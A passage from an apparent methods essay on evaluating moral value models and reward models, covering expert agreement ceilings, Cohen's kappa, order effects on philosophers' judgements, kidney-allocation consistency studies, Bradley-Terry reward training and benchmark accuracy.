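| Always "try again", or always "accept" | 3 |
| Accept a refusal only if it is fully autonomous | 5 |
| Equal weights, no bonus | 3, and one tie |
| Equal weights with the 2-point bonus | 4, and one tie |
| Published weights, no bonus | 5 |
| Published weights with the 2-point bonus | 6 |

The single rule needs no weights and no information about harm or benefit, yet it matches every verdict except the one on the virus patient. The full program does better only on that case, so the sign test gives *p* = 1. Cases involving other patients who have little to lose and whose refusals are less than fully autonomous would help compare the two, because the rule would have the doctor try again with all of these patients, while the program would accept some of their refusals.

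Equal weights do badly here, but in other fields they have been surprisingly hard to beat. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. The predictors were each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Dawes put the three on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Weights fitted to half the students gave a correlation of only 0.38 on the rest. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although comparable ratings were available for only 23 students.

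Fitted weights do worse when there is little data because they overfit. According to Dawes, they need at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases, or at least 45 to 60 verdicts for three duties.

Random weights are also a useful baseline. In another study Dawes reports, 80 students each predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten pieces of information, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Linear models fitted to each student's predictions did better, at 0.50, but so did linear models with random weights, at 0.51, as long as each weight had the right sign. Equal weights reached 0.60. So the success of the fitted models was no evidence that they had captured anything special about the students' priorities and applied it more consistently.

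### Predicting experts without reasoning as they do

Crude sums work well when more of each feature always favours the same, known answer. Once experts have chosen and coded such features, many different weights produce similar results. Dawes gives an example with two unrelated features. One model doubles the weight of the first, another doubles the weight of the second, and the two models' totals have a correlation of 0.80.

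Harm and benefit are usually related in medical refusals, which makes such models agree even more. If harm and benefit have a correlation of 0.5, the models' totals have a correlation of 0.93. If harm and benefit also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the two models, despite their opposite priorities, choose the same action about 88% of the time.

A weighted sum can also predict the choices of people who do not add anything up. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a model *paramorphic*, meaning that it reproduces a judge's answers without describing how the judge reached them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) provide a recent example in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They used data from 55 people who had repeatedly chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. They fitted several types of model to 70% of each person's choices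 and used the models to predict the rest.

In the smaller of the two groups, a model based on weighted sums and the researchers' own model, which can learn that people ignore a feature or care only whether it passes a threshold, each got 90% right on average. A third model, which treats a decision as evidence building up over time, got 89%. These models describe very different ways of deciding, but their scores are so close that they give almost no reason to prefer one. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that there is little consensus among researchers on which type of model best captures moral thinking.

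Cousins and colleagues also simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having any dependents, and a point for having waited more than six years, with some random variation. The weighted sum had the wrong rule but still predicted 74% of this person's choices, while the researchers' model predicted 76%.

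A diagnostic case can separate the two models much more efficiently. Suppose two patients have both waited two years. The first has one dependent and would gain twelve years of life, while the second has four dependents and would gain eleven. The simulated person would usually choose the first patient, because the extra dependents earn no points, but a weighted sum that counts each dependent would probably choose the second.

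A model can predict well from a feature that nobody would consider relevant. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte imagine a program that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This program could agree with people more often than one that uses the animals' appearance. A value model might similarly learn that case descriptions mentioning a religion usually end with the doctor accepting a refusal of treatment.

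This matters to a patient who asks why the doctor is trying again and to anyone who wants to use the model on unfamiliar cases, but not much to someone who only wants predictions about similar cases.

### How case selection raises agreement

Value-model developers rarely pick cases at random. Many take them from textbooks, which often include a case because it illustrates a principle clearly. If the developers build the same principle into the model, the model will tend to agree with the verdict. Pontier and Hoorn say they chose medical ethics because it has a relatively high level of consensus. That makes it a sensible place to start, but also makes their test easier than one in a more contested field.

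Other developers collect many cases and keep only those on which their experts agree. Suppose the experts are unanimous on 40% of cases, and a model matches them on 95% of these and matches the majority on 60% of the rest. Its agreement rate over all cases is 74%, but the developers would report 95%.

Selecting cases on which experts agree also removes most of the cases on which rival models disagree, because considerations strong enough to lead the experts to agree will usually lead reasonable models to agree too. If two models differ on 2% of the unanimous cases, 15% of the others and about 10% overall, a team would need about 300 random unanimous cases to find six disagreements, compared with about 60 random cases from the full set.

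Developers have a reason to leave out contested cases, since it is unclear what a model should match when experts disagree. They can still report how many cases they left out and how often the rival models differed on them.

A ready-made vignette also makes a case easier by picking out the facts that matter. Without one, a nurse would have to find a patient's irrational fear of antibiotics in pages of notes about sleep, meals and visitors.

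In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that nearly all tests of language models' ethical competence use ready-made cases of this kind. They found 69 papers, half of them from 2024, by searching for tests published since 2020 and then following citations in both directions until nothing new appeared. All but one of the papers asked for verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

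Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 of the papers (54%), staged everyday scenarios in 24 (35%), and real-world cases in 14 (20%), with some papers using more than one kind. In 66 papers the test cases were fixed in advance, in sets ranging from eight medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. The reviewers judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the morally relevant details. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. That percentage is rhetorical, but the counts show that high scores in this literature are little evidence that a model would notice a moral problem by itself.

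### Testing whether models find the relevant facts

Kilov and Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, whose two experiments compared language models with people on both kinds of scenario. The first used 12 vignettes from four published sources. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered five questions about each vignette: which features mattered morally, how much each mattered, why, what conclusion followed, and what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions for three vignettes each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

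The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. GPT-4o rewrote 30 unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. The scenarios now mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Twelve professional philosophers and a new group of 22 lay people answered the questions, and 586 people judged the results.

The researchers estimated each system's strength relative to the lay answers. The table converts their estimates for the first question, finding the relevant features, into the share of comparisons a system would be expected to win against a lay answer. A dash means the share was not significantly different from half.

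| System | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Professional philosophers | not included | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any of the five questions. On the new scenarios, three did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from the lay answers in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. So the models fell short mainly in finding the relevant features, which a ready-made vignette already provides.

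Some of these differences could be due to chance. The second experiment compared seven systems with the lay answers on five questions, and 35 comparisons would produce one or two false positives on average even if there were no real differences. Claude's result is too strong to be a false positive, but DeepSeek's 47% could be one. Different people also wrote the lay answers in the two experiments, so better answers from the second group could partly explain the reversal.

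The philosophers' result is harder to interpret. They did no better than the lay people on any question. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or the judges, who were members of the public, may not have recognised better answers. On average, about 73% of the judges of a given pair chose the more popular answer. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because groups of this size would average a little over 60% if everyone chose at random.

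A direct test of how much the writing matters would give some models an ethicist's short summary of each refusal and others the full notes from which the ethicist wrote it. Two models that agree on every summary might disagree on some patients' notes, and a test using only summaries could not identify those patients as diagnostic cases.

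## How far experts agree with one another and with themselves

An expert's verdict on a diagnostic case is good evidence only if other experts, or the same expert a week later, would probably give it too. Suppose each ethicist on a panel independently gives the panel's settled view on 85% of two-option cases and the opposite answer on the rest. Two of them agree whenever both give the settled view or both depart from it, which happens with probability

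0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

A model that always gives the experts' settled view agrees with any one expert 85% of the time. This is the *agreement ceiling*, the highest agreement any model could reach, given that experts differ from one another and from their own earlier answers.

A model that reaches this ceiling agrees with the ethicists more often than they agree with one another (85% against 74.5%), but only because it always gives the settled view. It could hardly score 95% on a large test without leakage or a favourable choice of cases. If the model has to match a majority instead, the ceiling rises to about 94% with three ethicists and about 97% with five, provided they depart from the settled view independently.

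GenEth matched 95 of the 112 answers (85%) that four outside ethicists gave to its 28 questions. No set of answers could have matched more, because the ethicists disagreed with one another on some questions.

Disagreement also weakens each verdict as evidence. If ethicists give the settled view 85% of the time, one verdict for that view favours a model that gives it over a rival that gives the opposite by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. But diagnostic cases are often close calls. If ethicists give the settled view on such a case only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and it takes six verdicts in a row for the same model to push the combined ratio above 9 to 1.

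### Cohen's kappa

Two ethicists who both accept most refusals will often agree even if they pick out different patients as exceptions. In 1960, Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each person gave each answer at the same overall rate but independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

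Suppose two ethicists judge 100 refusals. Both would accept 74, both would try again with 14, and they disagree on the other 12, with each accepting six that the other would not. They therefore agree on 88%. Each accepts 80 refusals, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.625. A model that accepted every refusal would agree with either ethicist 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

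Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts go one way. If the settled view is "accept" in half the cases, two ethicists from the panel at the start of this section have a kappa of 0.49. If it is "accept" in 90% of cases, their kappa falls to 0.26, although they are just as reliable and still agree 74.5% of the time.

In an extreme example from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether 100 rewritten dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed on 98, the number expected by chance, so kappa was 0.

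*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) shows a milder version of this. Physicians marked language models' answers as correct or not. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a weak model, which got 13.6% right, and on 82.9% of the answers from a stronger one. But kappa was lower for the weak model (0.618) than for the stronger one (0.656).

That study also reports an adjusted kappa, which for two categories is 2*p*ₒ − 1. This removes the penalty for lopsided verdicts, but it is only raw agreement on a different scale. Reporting agreement separately for each answer is more informative. In the example of 100 refusals, when one ethicist accepts a refusal, the other does too 92.5% of the time, but when one would try again, the other agrees only 70% of the time.

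### Ethicists and philosophers on the same cases

Researchers have rarely given several clinical ethicists the same cases and measured how often they agree. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) noted that few studies had compared how consultants work. They gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four wanted to build a consensus among the people involved, but the American and Japanese experts differed in their assessments and recommendations. With four experts and one case, the study is far too small to estimate how often clinical ethicists agree.

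*PrinciplismQA* (2025) gives a better estimate for a related task. Three clinical experts independently graded 480 answers to medical-ethics questions, and their intraclass correlation was 0.67. An automated grader reached 0.71 against the experts' average. It probably did slightly worse than another expert would, although the paper describes its result as slightly better than the human figure. An average of three experts is less noisy than any one of them, so if 0.67 is the correlation between single experts, a fourth expert should reach about 0.75 against the average.

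Agreement also depends on what the ethicists think they are reporting. *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* considers a consultant who holds an uncommon opinion and could give that opinion, the common one, or both. METHAD's ethicists predicted what a committee would decide. Ethicists who predict the common view will probably agree with one another more than ethicists who give their own, so a model's makers should publish the exact question they asked.

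Much more is known about philosophers. A 2020 survey of 1,785 of them included two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. About 63% would switch, 13% would not, and the rest gave another answer. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Here 22% would push him, 56% would not, and 22% gave another answer.

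Among philosophers who picked a side, two chosen at random would agree about 71% of the time on the switch case and 60% on the footbridge case. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 83% of them on the switch and 72% on the footbridge. These limits come mostly from lasting differences of opinion. Among philosophers who had also answered in 2009, the largest net shift on any question was about 6 points, towards not switching, although individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

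### Order and wording

Philosophers' judgements also depend on things they would presumably call irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and a second case, in which someone either pushes a person into the path of a runaway boxcar or drops them there through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the scenario and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

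On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated switching 3.2 on average when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second, a medium-sized effect (0.62 standard deviations). Among those who saw the pushing case, 24% rated pushing and switching the same when they read the switch case first, compared with 45% when they read it second. So for at least 21% of people, whether they rated the two cases the same depended on the order.

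The wording of a choice had a larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options stated how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced either effect. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two boxcar cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but not significantly so. Neither the delay nor having held a stable opinion beforehand reduced the effects.

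The evidence about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, is less consistent. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that in the first study, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, which was not a significant difference.

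Trolley cases are close calls by design, and a one-point shift on a seven-point scale need not reverse a verdict. Order effects in these cases therefore don't show that ethicists' verdicts on ordinary refusals are equally fragile. But anyone who collects verdicts should give each expert the cases in a different random order. If all the experts read them in the same order, it will push their verdicts the same way, which will look like agreement.

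### People who chose between kidney patients again and again

The best evidence on whether people agree with themselves comes from lay people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients, changing the layout to make them harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

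Stability was the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that favored the patient they chose more often. In the second study, it was above 99% on average for three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. The scale is generous, because someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

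In one controversial pair of patients, the first would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, but on average each person gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. A model that predicted the same answer for everyone could match at most 53% of these choices, while one that predicted each person's usual answer could match 86%.

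Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73–75% for models of different people. The researchers found this gap surprisingly small. But part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each one to only 60 choices. Even models fitted to a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed with one another only about 88% of the time. The models used to compare different people also had the advantage of more data, because the researchers fitted each one to all of a person's sessions.

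A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Only these 404 of the 1,410 people who started continued that long, so the others may have been less careful.

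The researchers then trained models on each person's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. For people whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable in both respects. In the unstable group, models trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate as the person made more choices.

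Interviews give some idea of why people change their judgements. Of the 20 people who explained their kidney allocation decisions in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four changed their minds during the interview and six were unsure of some judgements. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

Close calls are the most informative cases for fitting a model because they show where a person draws the line, but they are also the cases on which people waver most. Asking again helps. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. But if she has no preference, the majority will be as random as a single answer, which is another reason to accept "either" as an answer.

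Some changes in a person's answers are improvements. A person who settles on a new answer after thinking about waiting times has changed her standard, and averaging her answers would describe neither the old standard nor the new one. Keswani and colleagues found that the most stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people could have been getting tired or working out what they thought. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they also need to ask for reasons.

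All these participants were lay people making hypothetical choices. Practising ethicists may be more consistent over time, which a team can easily check by having them judge ten of the same cases again a few weeks later.

### What to do with disagreement

Suppose six of ten ethicists would accept a patient's refusal and four would try again. A model's makers can handle this disagreement in several ways.

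| Method | What the model should say about this patient | Best possible agreement with the ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept | 60% |
| Keep only consensus cases | Nothing, because the makers drop the case | Not measured |
| Predict the spread | 60% of ethicists would accept | Not a match of verdicts; the predicted share can be exact |
| Model each ethicist | Accept for six, try again for four | 100%, if each is consistent |

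Majority voting removes much of the noise when experts share a standard and make independent mistakes, but it works badly when their standards differ. If six of ten experts always put autonomy first and the other four always put welfare first, a model trained on majority verdicts will produce outputs that contradict the four whenever autonomy and welfare conflict.

Majority verdicts can also be impossible for a value model to match. Suppose three experts rank patients A, B and C for one kidney. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that gives each patient a score can match at most two of these majority verdicts, although it could match any one expert perfectly.

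Consensus cases have clear answers, but a test limited to them overstates agreement in ordinary use.

A doctor can learn that a case is contested from a model that predicts the spread of expert verdicts, but not from one that outputs only "accept". Testing such a prediction takes many experts, because the share who accept in a random sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true share is 60%. The same spread can also have different causes. Ten ethicists who each accept a case 60% of the time produce, on average, the same split as six who always accept it and four who never do. To tell these apart, researchers have to put the case to the same people again.

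Modelling each expert separately keeps both kinds of information, but it requires many verdicts from each. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on one person's choices made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's. This does not prove that separate models are better, because the pooled model was also a different type of model and learned from a smaller share of each person's choices. The controversial kidney pair is stronger evidence, since no pooled model could have matched more than 53% of the choices on it. Individual models suit a tool that advises one doctor, but a hospital that wants a single policy still has to decide how to combine them, which is itself a moral decision.

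### Independent and blind raters

Anyone who helped to build a model should not also test it, because her agreement with it may show only that the model learned from her. One of GenEth's five ethicists had helped to build its model.

Experts who test the model should give their verdicts before they see its answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lok Chan and colleagues in which feedback and its apparent source influenced people's kidney decisions. Suppose the ethicists on the panel, who each give the settled view 85% of the time, first see that view labelled as the model's answer. If each ethicist adopts it in a third of the cases where she would otherwise have departed from it, her agreement with the model rises from 85% to 90%, and the ethicists' agreement with one another rises from 74.5% to 82%. The model would seem better and the panel more reliable, although neither has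 improved.

For the same reason, experts should not discuss the cases until all of them have answered. Discussion may well improve their judgement, and a team can collect a second set of verdicts after it. The team should report the two sets separately, because only the first shows how far the experts agreed before influencing one another.

### Whether ethicists are moral experts

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The great majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided over whether philosophers are also better at judging them. Most thought so, though philosophers have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

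There are better reasons to consult ethicists. Someone who has worked through hundreds of refusals knows that depression can distort a decision, has heard the main arguments on each side, and is likely to notice when verdicts on two patients conflict. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* (2021) explains that almost all the early experiments tested lay people, so defenders of philosophers' judgements could fairly object that the results might not apply to trained philosophers.

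Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich argue that this defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from ordinary people's and better, meaning less open to irrelevant influences. The studies of order and wording are strong evidence against the second condition, at least for familiar puzzles. Moral judgement also lacks the feedback that helps people improve in other fields. A surgeon usually learns whether the patient recovered, but an ethicist who wrongly advises accepting a refusal may never discover the mistake.

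Other objections concern authority. In *Liberal-Democratic Values and Philosophers' Beliefs about Moral Expertise*, Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) suggest that some philosophers deny that moral experts exist because they dislike the idea of experts telling citizens how to live. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider this a bad inference, since liberal-democratic values bear on how a society should use moral expertise, not on whether anyone has it. Hospitals can treat these questions separately. Guidance from the American Medical Association (2022) describes ethics consultants as advisers and educators whose recommendations neither patients nor doctors should have to accept.

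A model's makers can test how much the choice of experts matters by giving the same cases to ethicists, doctors and patients. If the groups give similar verdicts, the makers can test the model on far more people at lower cost, but they can no longer claim that it has captured something only ethicists know. If the groups differ, the makers must justify following the ethicists. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites a study of organ allocation in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies, so a model that agreed closely with one group would have disagreed with the others.

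## Preference models with more parameters than labels

The largest value models now in use are reward models, the neural networks that score an AI system's outputs during its training. Developers fit them to between tens of thousands and a few million human or AI-generated comparisons, and the networks often have billions of free parameters. They predict new verdicts well above chance, even though they have far more parameters per verdict than the model with three weights and a bonus rule, which seemed too flexible for six verdicts.

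### Fitting scores to comparisons

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what the doctor should do about his father, who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. The chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A recommends accepting the refusal and answer B recommends trying again, and a labeller says which is better. The reward model reads the question with each answer and gives each a score, *r*. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

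P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual verdicts as probable as possible. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, it does this by minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

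loss = ln(1 + e^(*r*_rejected − *r*_chosen))

When a preference model scores answer A 1.5 higher than answer B, the logistic loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if she chose B. The gradient on the score difference is about 4.5 times as large in the second case. If four in five labellers choose A, the loss is lowest at a score difference of ln 4, or 1.39, where the model gives A an 80% probability of being chosen. If every labeller chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the final difference depends on when training stops.

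The comparisons determine only differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves every probability unchanged, so a 2.0 for advice about an antibiotic and a 3.0 for a poem don't mean that the poem is better. Even within one prompt, if labellers compared only A with B and C with D, their verdicts don't determine whether A is better than C. The network still scores both, using what it has learned from other data.

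### Why parameter counts stopped being informative

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a popular public reward model, has 8 billion parameters. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), its makers trained it on about 80,000 comparisons, or one for every 100,000 parameters. With 16-bit parameters, the bound for choosing from a finite list of rules requires about 890 billion random comparisons before a perfect fit guarantees 90% agreement on new ones. An earlier version of the model nevertheless scored 73% on RewardBench 2, a test of mostly unpublished prompts, where guessing scores about 25%.

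A network of this size could match almost any set of verdicts. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a simple network with 2*n* + *d* parameters that can produce any outputs for *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. Suppose 80,000 comparisons involve 160,000 different answers, each described by 4,096 numbers. About 324,000 parameters would then be enough to give every answer any score, and the Skywork model has roughly 25,000 times as many.

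The construction shows that such settings exist, but ordinary training might never find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained several networks once on the true labels and once on random labels. The table gives their results without *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

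| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52% | 100% | 10% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 51% | 99.3% | 11% |

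The networks fitted random labels about as well as true ones, so a perfect fit to the training labels has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Parameter count is no better guide to accuracy on new images, since the network with the most parameters scored 34 percentage points lower than Inception. No other property of the network alone could explain the results either, because the same network predicted well after training on true labels and at chance after training on random ones. Regularisation raised Inception's test accuracy only modestly, from 86% to 89%.

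A developer could run the same check on a reward model by training it on coin flips instead of the labellers' verdicts. If the model fits those too, its fit to the real verdicts is not evidence that it is correct.

These results are consistent with the older theory of capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory guarantees that accuracy on training cases will be close to accuracy on new ones if the family of models has low capacity. A high-capacity family lacks this guarantee but may still predict well. The paper also describes a 2019 finding by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues that, as models grow, test error often falls, rises until the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again.

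Part of the explanation is *implicit regularisation*: the training procedure leads to some perfect fits rather than others without an explicit rule for choosing between them. Suppose a weighted sum learns from cases in which harm and benefit always have the same number, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the verdicts perfectly, such as 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Starting from zero, it changes both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the perfect fits. Zhang and colleagues show that a version of this holds for linear models in general.

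Many researchers call this tendency a preference for simple models and treat it as an instance of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new cases, and that what counts as simple depends on how we choose to describe the model. The tendency helps only if it suits the data. In the example, no case shows that harm and benefit deserve equal weight, and a case in which a patient faces harm without losing any benefit could show that the 0.5 is wrong.

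Pretraining also matters. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it doesn't have to learn from the labels what an antibiotic is or how people argue about consent. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting points and found that in some subjects the starting model mattered far more than the comparisons. On mathematics, reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was good at mathematics, beat ones built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Malik and colleagues did not train a reward model without pretraining, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining.

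A pretrained network can even learn one person's taste from few labels. *TIGER* (2026) describes five 27-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on one rater's ratings. Two of the raters were doctoral researchers, who had each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the other three were language models acting as researchers. Each reward model predicted its own rater's preferences better than any of the others did.

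Counting parameters helped readers judge how far to trust a small model's fit, but for neural networks they have to rely on held-out verdicts. Once a model is frozen, its number of parameters doesn't affect how precisely a test measures its agreement with those verdicts. If a model agrees with labellers on 75% of 1,000 random new comparisons, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, whether the model has three parameters or 8 billion.

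This makes leakage more damaging, since no other evidence can make up for a contaminated test. Skywork's developers removed 4,957 training pairs after finding that they overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench, which was the standard test at the time.

Noisy verdicts are another reason to ignore the training score, since a network that memorises them can score 100% in training, well above the agreement ceiling. Developers have usually trained on each comparison only once to prevent memorisation, although Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped.

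### Accuracy on new comparisons

A reward model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on where the test's verdicts come from. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on three sets of paired answers. All the judges in the table are *generative* reward models, language models that write out a judgement instead of producing only a score.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, in pairs | HelpSteer3 (human annotators) | PPE (human preferences) |
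|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 93.1% | 79.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 92.6% | 76.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 78.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 74.1% | 65.2% |

The judges do much better on RewardBench 2 because most of its items are designed to have one right answer. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and most are paired with one good answer and three bad ones. For a request such as "answer without the letter u", a program checks which answers comply. For factual questions, two language models have to agree on which answers are accurate. For general questions, the bad answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they don't properly answer the original. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise certain kinds of failure, but not that it agrees with people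 about which answers are better.

In the original format, the model has to rank the good answer above all three bad ones. A model that gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently, succeeds on only 73% of items. The best model in the 2025 results scored 84.1% overall, with 98% on staying on topic but 66% on following precise instructions. It still had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the conventional reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026). The test is much harder than its predecessor. Another model scored 95.0% on the old version and 76.5% on the new one.

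Human preferences are harder to predict. *DualEval* (2026) reports tests of two reward models on 891 pairs for which people had chosen a clear winner. The proprietary model predicted the winner 75% of the time and the public one 62%. On coding, the public model got only 57% of 195 pairs right, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Leaving out ties probably made the test easier.

These scores mean little unless we know how often people agree on the same pairs, and recent text benchmarks seldom report this. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported both figures for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. The labellers who supplied its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on. When pairs of people agree 73% of the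 time, the agreement ceiling can be as high as about 84%, so those models may have had considerable room to improve.

*IsoVRBench* (2026) scores people and reward models on the same pairs of videos. Each test used 45 pairs with a known difference, such as one video coming from a weaker generator. People scored between 84% and 100% and beat the best of nine models on every test, though on two tests the lead was within the margin of error. But when raters compared videos from three trained generators, with no built-in right answer, two raters agreed only 59.4% of the time. At that level of agreement, no model could match more than about 72% of individual raters' choices.

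Newer benchmarks test for specific weaknesses. RM-Bench, described in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), combines subtle errors with changes in style, so that a model that judges presentation rather than content will often choose the wrong answer. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark that also rephrases prompts and checks whether the model still ranks the answers in the same order. For AI systems that operate computers, *OSReward* (2026) gives about 90% as a common minimum for a judge used in training, and the best judge it tested reached 89.7%.

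### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

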